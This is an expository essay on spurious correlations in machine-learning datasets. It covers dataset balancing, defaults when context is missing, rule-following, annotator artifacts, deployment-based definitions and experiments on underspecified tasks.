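Gardner and colleagues think the data is flawed if a program can score well by reading only the adjective. Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky disagree in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. They argue that nobody can remove every such correlation by balancing the data, and that we shouldn't want to, because competent readers use these correlations too.

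### Words, pairs and whole texts

Their first example is a training set of four tiny reviews, with two more for testing.

| | Review | Correct label | Answer from memorized word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "very good" | positive | positive |
| Training | "very bad" | negative | negative |
| Training | "not good" | negative | negative |
| Training | "not bad" | positive | positive |
| Test | "not very good" | negative | positive |
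| Test | "good" | positive | a guess |

In the training set, each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. A model can fit the set by learning what the words mean in English or by memorizing a label for each pair of words. A model that memorizes the pairs predicts praise for "not very good" because the phrase contains "very good", and it has no memorized pair to use for "good" alone.

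We could balance the pairs too. Adding "not very good" with a negative label makes "very good" occur once with each label. But Gardner and colleagues distrust "amazing" because context can reverse its meaning, and context can also reverse the meaning of longer phrases. "This film is not very good, it is magnificent" is praise, and sarcasm can reverse an entire review. If this is a reason to balance single words, it is equally a reason to balance pairs, triples and so on.

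The second example is the function XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so 01 and 10 give 1, while 00 and 11 give 0. The two inputs together determine the output, though neither predicts it alone. To balance the pairs of inputs, we would have to add each pair again with the opposite output. Each pair would then appear equally often with both outputs, and no rule could do better than guessing.

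The same holds for any dataset. Suppose the longest text has n words and we balance every combination of up to n words. A text of n words is itself such a combination, and no other text contains it, so its copies must divide evenly among the labels. A text of n − 1 words may also occur inside longer texts, but those already divide evenly, so its own copies must do so too. Continuing down to single words, we find that every text has evenly divided labels and there is nothing left to learn. (The argument assumes that nobody adds longer texts after the balancing.)

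Gardner and colleagues never asked for that much, since they limit their condition to simple features. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balance removes every spurious correlation but keeps enough information to learn from. Partial balance is possible in artificial tasks such as parity, which extends XOR to d inputs and where the answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd. If every combination of inputs is equally common, any d − 1 inputs carry no information about the answer, but all d together determine it.

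Such data can be hard to learn from, however. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, use features with the value +1 or −1 and a label equal to the product of k relevant features. The earlier table of four verdicts has this form with k = 2. If "terrible" and "not" each count as −1, "not terrible" comes to (−1) × (−1) = +1, which is praise. Suppose each feature has the average value μ, independently of the others. The average product of one feature and the label is then

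μ^(k − 1) for a relevant feature and μ^(k + 1) for an irrelevant one,

because a relevant feature cancels its own factor in the label. In balanced data μ is 0 and both averages are 0, so no single feature gives the learner a clue about which ones matter. With μ = 0.5 and k = 3, the averages are 0.25 and 0.0625, and the relevant features stand out.

Abbe and colleagues prove that this can affect training time when a few skewed inputs are mixed into mostly balanced data. If the skewed inputs are rare enough, a small network that trains on them first needs a number of steps roughly proportional to d, while a similar network that takes the data in random order can need at least on the order of d^2 steps. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) shows that correlations between the parts of a circuit and the final answer allow a network trained layer by layer to learn the circuit.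 These results concern artificial functions, but they suggest that the ordinary imbalance of language may help a learner identify which words express sentiment before it learns what reverses them.

### Defaults when context is missing

Schwartz and Stanovsky also make the stronger claim that complete balance would be undesirable even if achieved. Writers leave much of what they mean unstated, and readers fill it in. Their example is the question "who is the president of the U.S.?" The answer is Donald Trump in a conversation about 2019 and Josiah Bartlet in one about the first season of the television series *The West Wing*. Without context, a reader falls back on the current president, who was Joe Biden when they wrote the paper.

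An answer of this kind is a default, which a reader adopts unless the context suggests a different one. Common sense consists largely of defaults, such as that people are happy to receive gifts, that elephants are taller than zebras, and that a statue that doesn't fit into a suitcase is too large. All of these have exceptions (some gifts are unwanted, for example), but a reader who ignored the defaults because of the exceptions would understand less.

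Probability theory shows where the defaults enter. The probability of an answer, given only the question, is

P(answer | question) = Σ P(context | question) × P(answer | question, context),

where the sum runs over all possible contexts. The first factor records which contexts are likely, and balancing the data distorts it. Suppose that only the word "delicious" is legible in a damaged review. In Eisenstein's toy grammar with both betas at 0.9, 90% of reviews with that word are positive. A reader who knows this can guess correctly nine times out of ten, but a reader who has learned only from balanced reviews has to toss a coin. When the whole sentence is legible, both can be right every time. The default therefore costs the first reader nothing, provided that context can override it.

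A feature that plays no part in determining the answer can still improve predictions on cases the training data don't cover. In an example from Khani and Liang (2020), *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, the quantity to predict is 2a + 2b and the spurious feature is s = a + αb. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so it doesn't show how b affects the answer. Without s, a learner that favors small weights predicts 2a. With s, it predicts a + s, which equals 2a + αb. This is closer to the truth if α is 1 and further away if α is −1. Khani and Liang also prove that balancing s against the answer does not guarantee that removing s reduces the error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can improve accuracy on new data from the same source.

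Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that default associations can mislead. Many people think Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because a country's largest city is often its capital. Defaults can also become outdated. "Joe Biden" has been the wrong answer to their example question about who is the U.S. president since January 2025. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, such as associations between professions and gender, which they want to prevent models from learning.

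Balancing removes both the association between "cat" and contradiction and the default association with the president's name, but Schwartz and Stanovsky defend only the second kind. Since we can't tell the two kinds apart by frequency, Schwartz and Stanovsky need knowledge from outside the labels, as do the critics in the previous section.

### Richer contexts, abstention and less fine-tuning

Instead of balancing, they recommend three existing ideas. One is to train on more varied contexts, including negation, sarcasm, humor and metaphor. A model trained on examples where "amazing" appears only in praise should still interpret "not amazing" correctly. Training on varied contexts would keep the default association and teach the model what overrides it.

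They would also let models abstain or ask for clarification. As an example, they gave RoBERTa, trained on film reviews, the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't show whether the writer was pleased, but the model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" or "surprise". They suspect that models learn to rely on such words because most tasks require an answer and don't reward expressing uncertainty. They acknowledge that a single example can't establish this.

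This advice is in some tension with the rest of the paper, since they defend falling back on the likely answer and then recommend abstaining instead. The two are compatible if asking has a cost. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the idea that a question is worth as much as the improvement its answer brings. In the simplest case, the default is right with probability p, a correct answer is worth 1, and a question costs c and removes all doubt. Asking is then worthwhile only if

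1 − p > c.

A model needs a sense of how reliable its default is to apply this rule. Without defaults, it would have to ask about everything.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's last recommendation is to do less large-scale fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a big labeled dataset. They describe an arms race in which dataset builders removed the examples that existing models solved easily, developers trained larger models that solved the rest, and builders then filtered more aggressively. Accuracy rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG, a 2018 dataset about what happens next in a scene, and from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag, which used the same kind of filtering. Most such datasets stayed difficult for models for a year or two. Schwartz and Stanovsky attribute this to models finding ever subtler correlations, but the scores alone don't rule out that the models also understood more.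 They propose giving models few or no examples and putting the effort into large test sets. They warn that even a handful of examples can contain artifacts, and that a model may have learned others in its earlier training.

People now often give models tasks in ordinary language. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web and write long reports. In the logs of three junior researchers, they found 203 requests that the user had later reworded, and 176 of the final versions contained information missing from the original, most often the scope of the question. When they removed such details from existing test questions, the agents' reports met fewer of the original requirements, although their citations remained about as accurate. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing, and their searches relied more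 on terms found in neither the request nor the documents they had read.

These agents do have defaults, but they often differ from what the user wanted. The scoring is a little harsh, because a sensible answer to the vaguer question still loses points for omitting details that the agent never saw. In three of four conditions, agents that stated an assumption before answering lost more than agents that didn't notice anything was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the unnoticed gaps may have been mild enough for a default to fill.

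Other studies confirm that models rarely ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions like "Who was the president?" When asked to look for ambiguity, most recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply asked the questions, the models nearly always answered, and none asked for clarification in more than about 5% of cases.

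Training can change this. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) used questions that lacked necessary information, including school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. Models trained to reason at length were worse at recognizing unanswerable questions than people were, and worse than versions of the same models without that training. The researchers then rewarded small models for correct answers and correct abstentions, and penalized reasoning that continued after a model had determined whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. However, a missing quantity in a mathematics problem has no sensible default, whereas a missing year in a question about the president does. Schwartz and Stanovsky consider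 how to tell such cases apart an open research question.

### Natural training data and balanced tests

Gardner and colleagues ask what a test must exclude before a high score shows competence, while Schwartz and Stanovsky ask what a reader should believe when the context gives little information. These questions can have different answers. Eisenstein writes that a predictor that relies on negation being rare has not truly achieved competence. Both sides could agree with this, because a reader can know that negation is rare and still notice every "not".

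This suggests keeping the defaults in the training data and removing them from the test data. Gardner and colleagues' original proposal allows this. They write that balanced data are necessary to evaluate systems "and (presumably) to train them", but they end by suggesting different processes for collecting training and test data.

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) tried an extreme version. They grouped examples from the inference dataset MultiNLI that a trained model represents similarly, and treated the most common label in each group as the usual one. They then trained RoBERTa-large only on examples with the usual label and tested it on the exceptions. It scored 50.5%, compared with 71.9% after training on all the data or on a random sample of the same size. On the ordinary test, accuracy fell only from 90.4% to about 88%. Returning a fifth of the exceptions to the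 training data recovered about half of the loss, but adding more helped much less.

Although the experiment was meant as a demanding test of models rather than a way to train them, it shows that a model trained only on the usual cases learns the default without learning when it doesn't apply. This supports Gardner and colleagues' concern about skewed training data. A modest number of exceptions made a large difference, which also fits the advice to add richer contexts. But balancing can also lower accuracy. Wu and colleagues' filtered training data did so on the full SNLI test, though perhaps more because models lost artifacts like "cat" than because they lost useful defaults.

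Balancing only the test data answers the complaint that balance deprives a model of common sense, because the model can still learn default associations in training. But balancing has no natural stopping point, so the designer must decide how far to go. If a test is balanced only for individual words, a model can score above chance by memorizing pairs of words. A test balanced for whole texts would be useless, because nobody could score above chance.

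A balanced test also cannot measure whether a model's defaults are good. If the test shows only the word "delicious" and half of the correct answers are positive, a reader with an accurate default does no better than a reader with no default. Measuring defaults requires a separate test that provides little context and keeps each answer as frequent as it is in ordinary use.

An experiment that could decide between the two sides would train three copies of the same model on equal amounts of text: one on natural text, one on natural text with added exceptions, and one on text balanced for single words. It would then test each copy on short texts with missing context, and again with an added clause that reverses the usual answer. If the balanced copy guessed worse on the short texts and handled the reversals no better, Schwartz and Stanovsky would be right about training data. If the copies trained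 on natural text kept giving the usual answer after the reversals, that would favor Gardner and colleagues. All three copies might instead guess equally well on the short texts because the model acquired its defaults in pretraining, before any training on labels. Balancing the labeled data would then do little harm to common sense, and the dispute would mostly concern the much larger body of pretraining text.

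## The view that specifications, annotators and deployment supply the intended features

Gardner and colleagues, Eisenstein, and Schwartz and Stanovsky all had to rely on knowledge from outside the data. That knowledge could come from a written specification of the task, the people who labeled the data, or what we expect to happen where people use the model. Each source supplies information that the labels lack, but the sources can conflict on whether a feature is intended.

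### A written definition of entailment

A single sentence can cover every input, whereas a label covers only one. In the earlier example, two teams collected the same texts, one to detect Spanish and the other to detect code. Two short questions distinguish their tasks: "Is this text in Spanish?" and "Is this text a program?"

The three kinds of caption in SNLI come from a specification. Bowman and colleagues told workers to decide what was definitely true, possibly true or definitely false using "only the caption and what you know about the world". Under these instructions, the word "cat" alone is an unintended feature, because whether a caption is false of a photograph depends on what is in the photograph. The word "not" matters whenever it changes whether the caption is true. We can draw both conclusions without any statistics, and we can do the same for words that never occur in the data.

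The definition has gaps, though, and Bowman and colleagues describe how hard they were to close. In one of their examples, a boat sinks in the Pacific in the first sentence and in the Atlantic in the second. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral otherwise. A general policy doesn't help much. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, almost nothing counts as a contradiction except sweeping universal claims. If they always assume it, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court, because no single event is both.

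Bowman and colleagues avoided most of this by tying both sentences to one photograph. Even so, workers had to make an assumption that nobody stated. The instructions give "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false caption for a picture of two dogs running through a field, but it is false only if the pets are those two dogs. The researchers also kept adding to a page of frequently asked questions, for instance to stop people from reusing one sentence for many captions, which they had not thought to forbid at the start.

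### Plus and quus

Could a long enough specification close every gap? Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains an argument that it could not. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), someone who has never dealt with numbers above 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic then suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

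x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. If the skeptic is right, the person should answer 5 to go on using "plus" as before.

Kripke's quus resembles Goodman's grue, but it raises a question about what someone meant rather than which regularity we should expect to continue. Kripke's skeptic grants the person perfect memory and complete knowledge of their own mind, then asks which fact in that mind makes it true that they meant plus.

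Saying that the person learned a general rule, not a list of sums, doesn't solve the problem, because the words in the rule also need interpreting. Suppose the rule for adding x and y is to count out x marbles, count out y marbles, push the heaps together and count them all. The person has counted only a limited number of heaps, so "count" may always have meant an operation that matches counting for small heaps and gives 5 for large ones. A further rule that explains "count" will contain further words that need interpreting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* describes the resulting dilemma. Either the explanations never end, or we stop at some rule and must say why that one, unlike all the others, has only one possible interpretation.

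The definition of entailment is also open to reinterpretation. "Definitely false" might mean definitely false for captions of up to 100 words and definitely true for longer ones. We could add that the definition applies to captions of any length, but the skeptic can then reinterpret "any length". Like a dataset, a specification is finite, consisting of some words and a few illustrations.

Some replies to Kripke resemble replies to Goodman. David Lewis argued in 1983 that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and that quus is less natural to mean because it is "worse by a disjunction". James Shaw has more recently defended a similar answer based on our ordinary ideas of regularity and uniformity. Critics object that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which hypothesis about their past usage is most natural. Even if Lewis and Shaw are right about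 quus, their answer doesn't help with the boats, because "the same event" and "perhaps different events" are both natural readings.

### Does shared practice stop the regress?

Kripke's own answer, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up looking for a fact about the lone speaker. We may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if Jones's answers agree with the community's often enough, especially on easy sums, and the mistakes look like ordinary ones. Talking this way is useful because it helps us find, say, a grocer who will count out five apples as we would. Dataset builders do something similar. When Bowman and colleagues had a sample of SNLI checked, they found that some workers were guessing at random, threw out those answers, and limited the job to about 30 trusted workers.

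Shared practice stops the regress for practical purposes, since no worker reverses the labels for long captions, but it does not stop it in theory, because the community's practice is also finite. All the sums anyone will ever do are compatible with a function that differs from addition only on numbers too large for anyone to write down. Wright (1984) reads Wittgenstein as saying that communal practice can support a "thinner" notion of correct usage, but that the community does no better than a lone speaker at establishing objective meaning. The appeal to the community also faces a circularity problem. "Check whether Jones agrees with the community" is itself a rule, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who denies that there are facts about following rules has trouble explaining what following this one involves.

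John McDowell thinks the regress rests on a mistaken assumption, that we must interpret a rule before we can understand it. In his view, a person brought up in the practice of adding can add without interpreting a rule. If he is right, only people who share the practice avoid the regress. They can then follow a specification because of training that its words don't contain. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model given the same words will act on them as a trained person would.

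None of this favors labels over specifications, because the skeptic's argument, if it works, applies to every rule, including the rule for using the label "contradiction". For anyone building a dataset, the boat example is a more serious worry than the skeptic's argument, because competent readers actually disagree about it.

### Annotators and their instructions

If a specification depends on its readers, the intended features might be the ones the annotators used when they wrote or chose the labels. This view is plausible because the dataset is a sample of how the annotators applied their own rule, whatever the instructions were meant to say. Annotators also know more than their labels record. If someone has marked Spanish programs "yes" and English essays "no", those labels don't settle how to mark a Spanish essay, but the annotator can tell us.

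But annotators take part of their rule from the examples in their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the instructions for 14 language datasets, most of them for question answering. On average, the most common wording in a dataset's instruction examples appeared in 72.7% of those examples and 60.5% of the collected data. In Quoref, which tests whether a reader can work out who or what a text refers to, questions such as "What is the name" make up 36% of the instruction examples and nearly 60% of the data.

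These averages probably overstate the effect. For several datasets, the wording is just "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which people would use anyway. A typical set of instructions also had only about eight examples, so a single example changes the percentage a lot. The dataset MC-TACO provides better evidence. All three of its instruction examples about the duration of events use "how long", and so do 87.6% of the questions workers wrote, although "For how much time" would also have worked. When workers for MC-TACO and Quoref got instructions without examples, they used the favored wording much less.

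Parmar and colleagues also measured the effect on models by training a smaller and a larger version of the language model T5 on six of the datasets. When trained only on examples with the favored wording, the smaller version averaged 52.6 out of 100 on test examples with that wording and 44.0 on the rest. The larger version averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Training on all the data reduced the gap from 8.6 to 5.2 points for the smaller version and from 4.4 to 1.4 for the larger.

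A question that begins with "how long" can have a correct answer. This kind of priming therefore affects which inputs people write more than which answers are right, and it mainly widens the coverage gap. If we try to infer the task from what the annotators did, however, priming also obscures the intended task, because a task about the duration of events then looks like a task about "how long" questions.

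### Annotators' own habits

Annotators also bring habits that no instruction gave them. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three datasets that record who wrote each example. In one of them, OpenBookQA, only 84 people wrote the 5,457 multiple-choice science questions, and one person wrote 24% of them.

The researchers first trained BERT with and without a code that identified the writer. Adding the code raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, which should not have happened if the writer's identity had nothing to do with the answer. Accuracy also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that could be chance. BERT could recognize the most productive CommonsenseQA writers from their questions alone, so a model can often do without the code.

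They then tested models on questions from people whose work was absent from the training data. For five groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other two datasets, it fell for some groups and rose for others. The groups were small, so the individual figures are rough, but accuracy was lower for all five OpenBookQA groups.

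Geva and colleagues tested whether the model did worse on new writers' questions only because those questions were harder. They held out each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved between 10% and 30% of that person's questions into the training set. If difficulty were the only cause, this should have made little difference to accuracy on the rest. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had been missing something about the writer. On MultiNLI, where 380 people wrote roughly 400,000 pairs, accuracy hardly changed.

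A writer of science questions may agree with everyone else about the right answers but still tend to make the correct option the longest. That writer would be surprised to hear that length was part of the task. Annotators' habits therefore add features to the data that the annotators would reject.

### Mistakes and disagreement

The philosopher Paul Boghossian makes a more general version of this point. Suppose "horse" means whatever I am disposed to call a horse. If I am disposed to call certain cows horses on a dark night, I am not mistaken about them, because my word means "horse or cow". Similarly, if the intended rule is whatever the annotators answer, no annotator can mislabel anything.

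Boghossian considers a repair that counts only some of a speaker's dispositions and selects them without relying on the idea of correct use. Taking majority votes and excluding careless workers is a rough attempt at this. These methods handle slips well, but it is less clear what they achieve when careful people disagree.

Although 98% of the checked pairs in SNLI have a majority label, all five labels agreed for only 58.3%. In 6.8%, the majority chose a different label from the person who wrote the caption, who presumably knew which label it was meant to fit. Agreement was weakest for "neutral", at 0.60, compared with 0.77 for "contradiction", on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

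One premise is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella", and its hypothesis is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three annotators chose "neutral", one chose "entailment" and one chose "contradiction". The majority has a good case, since the costume might not be a fairy costume. The annotator who chose "entailment" may have been reading generously, while "contradiction" is hard to explain except as a slip. But the five labels do not record which dissenting vote was a slip and which came from another reading of the instructions.

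Bowman and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to uncertainty in the task itself. Taking the majority is a sensible way to settle on one label, but individual labels matched the majority's only 89% of the time, so the result may be a rule that nobody follows. The researchers, not the annotators, decided to use the majority label.

### Deployment and the diagonal dataset

Another approach is to call a feature right if it stays predictive where the model will be used. This avoids arguments about wording and about what anyone had in mind, and we can check the answer later by counting errors. It also clearly explains what is wrong with relying on "Spielberg". Mucsányi and colleagues define a spurious correlation this way, as one that holds during development but not in deployment.

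They use what they call a diagonal dataset to explain why this knowledge is necessary. Suppose the inputs are colored shapes and the training data fill only the diagonal of this table.

| | Circle | Triangle | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | no example | no example |
| Green | no example | 1 | no example |
| Blue | no example | no example | 2 |

A rule based on color and a rule based on shape both fit every label, but they give different labels to all six empty cells. By the formula given earlier, 3^(9 − 3) = 729 rules fit the labels, and more examples from the diagonal would eliminate none of them.

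Mucsányi and colleagues argue that either feature could be the right one, because a person chooses the deployment task and may choose either. An adversary who chose after training could always pick the feature that is harder for the model. They conclude that nobody can solve the problem from diagonal data alone. They add that conference papers often claim to solve it, but usually rely on a hidden assumption that brings in information about the deployment.

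Knowing that users will submit many red triangles does not determine whether the answer should be 0 or 1. One labeled red triangle would decide between color and shape, and a teacher could choose such examples on purpose, but whoever writes the label must already know what the task is about. A description of expected deployment therefore has to include what people there will count as a correct answer. Mucsányi and colleagues in effect accept this when they define the task as the factor that people want to recognize in deployment. Their definition still depends on what people intend, which deployment was supposed to replace.

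If the deployment data are diagonal too, both rules give the right answer every time, so expected deployment gives us no reason to call either feature unintended.

### Stable features that people still don't want

A feature can also stay predictive in deployment without being one the task intends. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use the example of filters for abusive messages. Some minorities receive so much abuse online that a mention of them predicts it, and there is no sign that this will change soon. A filter that uses this correlation will remove harmless posts that contain the word "gay" or "lesbian". Neither word is abusive, and the people who asked for the filter wanted it to catch abuse.

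Bell and Wang surveyed the research literature to find out what authors mean when they call a correlation spurious. In statistics, the word usually means that the correlation is not causal. Their search for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts returned 713. They kept 49 relevant papers from a random 200 and added 16 from bibliographies. They used these 65 to identify four kinds of reason, which they call frames, for calling a correlation spurious. They then found 222 more relevant papers among the remaining 513, for a total of 287.

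| Frame | What a model should use | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Correlations that hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | Correlations that are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | Correlations that do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | Correlations that a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. A paper could count under more than one heading. The second round started from categories made in the first, so it is only moderate evidence that no other categories exist, and Bell and Wang say their list is not exhaustive. The low figure for causal definitions is more striking, because such definitions would have been easy to recognize.

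Three of the frames correspond fairly well to the sources discussed here. We need a specification of the task to say that a feature is relevant, and sometimes the list of labels serves as that specification. For example, ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, includes a picture of a person holding up a fish. Only the fish is relevant, because the available labels include "tench" and "scuba diver" but not "angler".

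Generalizability depends on the expected deployment, and Bell and Wang complain that authors rarely name the deployment they have in mind. No useful correlation holds under all possible conditions, so the requirement to generalize is incomplete until someone specifies the conditions. Human-likeness, the criterion closest to the appeal to annotators, has similar problems, since people differ from one another and the aim of some tasks, such as medical diagnosis, is to do better than people.

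Whether a feature is harmful is a separate question from whether it is intended. Amazon once built a program to screen job applicants, and it marked down women's résumés because most of the résumés in its training data came from men. Suppose an employer's written criteria, past decisions and future decisions all favored men. The specification, annotators and deployment would then all support using gender as a feature, but people could still object to the task itself on the grounds that no model should use gender this way.

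### The metal token in hospital X-rays

Specifications, annotators and deployment imply different intended features in a case that Bell and Wang take from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues. A model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position indicates the hospital, and pneumonia is much more common at some hospitals than at others.

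Whether the metal token is an intended feature depends on how the specification is worded. If the specification is "Does this image show signs of pneumonia?", the token clearly is not an intended feature, since a piece of metal is no sign of disease. If it is "How likely is it that this patient has pneumonia?", the token is fair evidence, because patients at some hospitals really are more likely to have the disease. Both questions are natural descriptions of the project, and a developer could easily switch between them without noticing.

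If radiologists supplied the labels by examining the lungs, they would say that the token did not affect their answers, and moving it would not change them. Their labels would still be correlated with its position. The appeal to annotators therefore excludes the token only if we go by what they intended rather than by the pattern in their answers. However, a radiologist who knows that pneumonia is common at the hospital may reasonably take a faint shadow more seriously. That radiologist uses the same information as the model but doesn't get it from the token.

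If deployment determines which features are intended, the answer depends on the hospital. Suppose, using invented figures, that a certain shadow on the lungs is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five. At hospital A, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, the odds rise from 30:70 to 150:70, a probability of 68%. A model trained at hospitals A and B learns to combine the shadow with the position of the token, and is then deployed at hospital C.

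| Hospital | Token | Patients with pneumonia | True probability, given the shadow | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 30% | 68% | 68% |
| B | right | 2% | 9% | 9% |
| C (new) | left | 2% | 9% | 68% |

The token improves the estimates at the two original hospitals, so it is a good feature by the standard of deployment. At hospital C, it raises an estimated chance from 9% to 68%.

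Even at the original hospitals, a model can do well for the wrong reason. If each hospital contributes the same number of X-rays, a model that ignores the lungs and ranks every patient from A above every patient from B has an AUC of 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5. Within either hospital, the token is always in the same place, so the model's AUC is exactly 0.5. The token's position is stable and predictive across the two hospitals together, but it doesn't help a doctor at either one decide which patients are ill.

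The developers could avoid much of the conflict by having the model report only how strongly the lungs indicate pneumonia and letting each hospital combine this with its own pneumonia rate. The model would report the factor of five, and hospital C would calculate the correct 9%. This is a better specification than either of the two sentences above, but a developer would be unlikely to think of it before learning where the technicians put their tokens.

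## Does stating the task decide what a model learns from ambiguous labels?

Suppose the developers of the pneumonia model adopt the better specification, which asks the model to report only what the lungs show. The X-rays and labels have not changed, so the trained model may still rely on the metal token. Only experiments can show whether stating the task changes what a model learns. Researchers usually keep an ambiguous dataset fixed and vary what they tell the learner, so that any difference in its answers comes from the statement.

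### Two examples and a withheld category

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind, using a benchmark called AmbiBench. In each of its six tasks, a person or a model must answer X or Y according to one feature of a sentence, but every sentence has a second feature that could also decide the answer. For example, "The researcher is in the museum" has a human subject and an indoor location, and "The bear is in the meadow" has neither. If one is labeled X and the other Y, both features fit the labels. The learner then has to label a third sentence, such as "The bear is in the museum".

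The instruction above the examples either named the category that decided the answer or had "[category withheld]" in its place. People who saw the full instruction scored 100% on five of the six tasks. With the category withheld, people scored about 50%, as they would by guessing.

The exception was the task about negation, in which some sentences contained "may" and others "may not". People scored 100% on it even when they weren't told the category, although the examples fitted a rule about proper nouns just as well. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people have an inductive bias that makes negation stand out. Eisenstein found no reason in the toy grammar to single out negation, but people apparently do so unprompted. This habit helped them because negation was the intended feature, but on the proper-noun task it would give the wrong answer whenever the two features implied different letters.

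The models in this experiment are old. Two large OpenAI models trained with human feedback did almost as well as people when the instruction named the category. An equally large model without that training did poorly, and so did smaller models with it. So in 2022, stating a very simple task clearly did little to help most language models.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested whether more examples could do the same job as the instruction. They gave up to 20 labeled sentences in which the two features varied separately. Suppose each feature is present in half of the sentences, independently of the other. After n examples, both features still fit every label only if they matched in all n sentences or differed in all n. (Differing every time also counts, because the learner doesn't know in advance which letter goes with which feature.) The chance of this is

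(1/2)^(n − 1),

which is about 6% after five examples and 0.2% after ten. An ideal learner would therefore soon be right nearly every time. All the models fell well short of that, but the best one did better than the people, who may have tired over 20 questions. The extra examples helped only because the sentences mixed the features.

Fine-tuning on ambiguous examples also helped. The researchers took the large model trained without human feedback, fine-tuned it on 272 ambiguous examples from four of the tasks, and tested it on the other two. It matched the best model, whereas fine-tuning on similar examples with only one varying feature did not improve it. The model seems to have learned to use later examples to choose between two candidate features. It can't just have learned which feature to prefer, because the new tasks used different ones.

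When the task isn't stated, models fall back on their own defaults. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that GPT-3 models strongly preferred to label texts by sentiment rather than by surface features such as punctuation when both fitted the examples. Instructions could shift these preferences, but strong ones were hard to overcome. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), a model was given examples where [2, 5] gives 2 and [4, 3] gives 4, which fit both picking the first number and picking the even one. On new lists it never picked the even number. When the examples included [3, 4] giving 4, which rules out picking the first number, it picked the even number 94% of the time, so it had been able to apply the even-number rule all along but did not do so by default.

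### Thirty-seven features in competition

A 2026 study of feature strength measured such defaults on a much larger scale. It used 37 features of short texts, including the language, an emotional tone, and the presence of code, a planted word or a false claim. For each of the 663 pairs of features they could build, the researchers made a dataset like the one with Spanish programs and English essays, trained a classifier on it, and tested the classifier on the two missing combinations. They did this in both directions (for example, Spanish programs against English essays, and English programs against Spanish essays), which made 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

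The results were regular enough to summarize with one number per feature, much as the Elo system rates chess players. The strengths are chosen so that, as nearly as possible,

strength of A − strength of B = average log-odds that the classifier follows A rather than B,

where the average is over the two missing combinations. A difference of 3, for instance, corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. When the researchers left one pair out, calculated the strengths from all the others and used them to predict the winner, they were right for 92.4% of pairs under fine-tuning.

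Language was among the strongest features, and a classifier trained on Spanish programs and English essays learned to separate Spanish from English. Lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest. The researchers trained one classifier on emotional texts with false claims and neutral texts without them, then gave it a neutral passage about tides in which every sentence was absurdly false. The classifier grouped the passage with the neutral, truthful texts at odds of about 270 to 1.

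We can't infer what anyone intended from these strengths, because they are properties of the learner. A classifier that follows one feature is wrong for anyone who wanted the other, as with the two teams that collected the same texts, even if we can accurately predict which feature it will follow. It will usually be wrong for a team that wants to detect lies.

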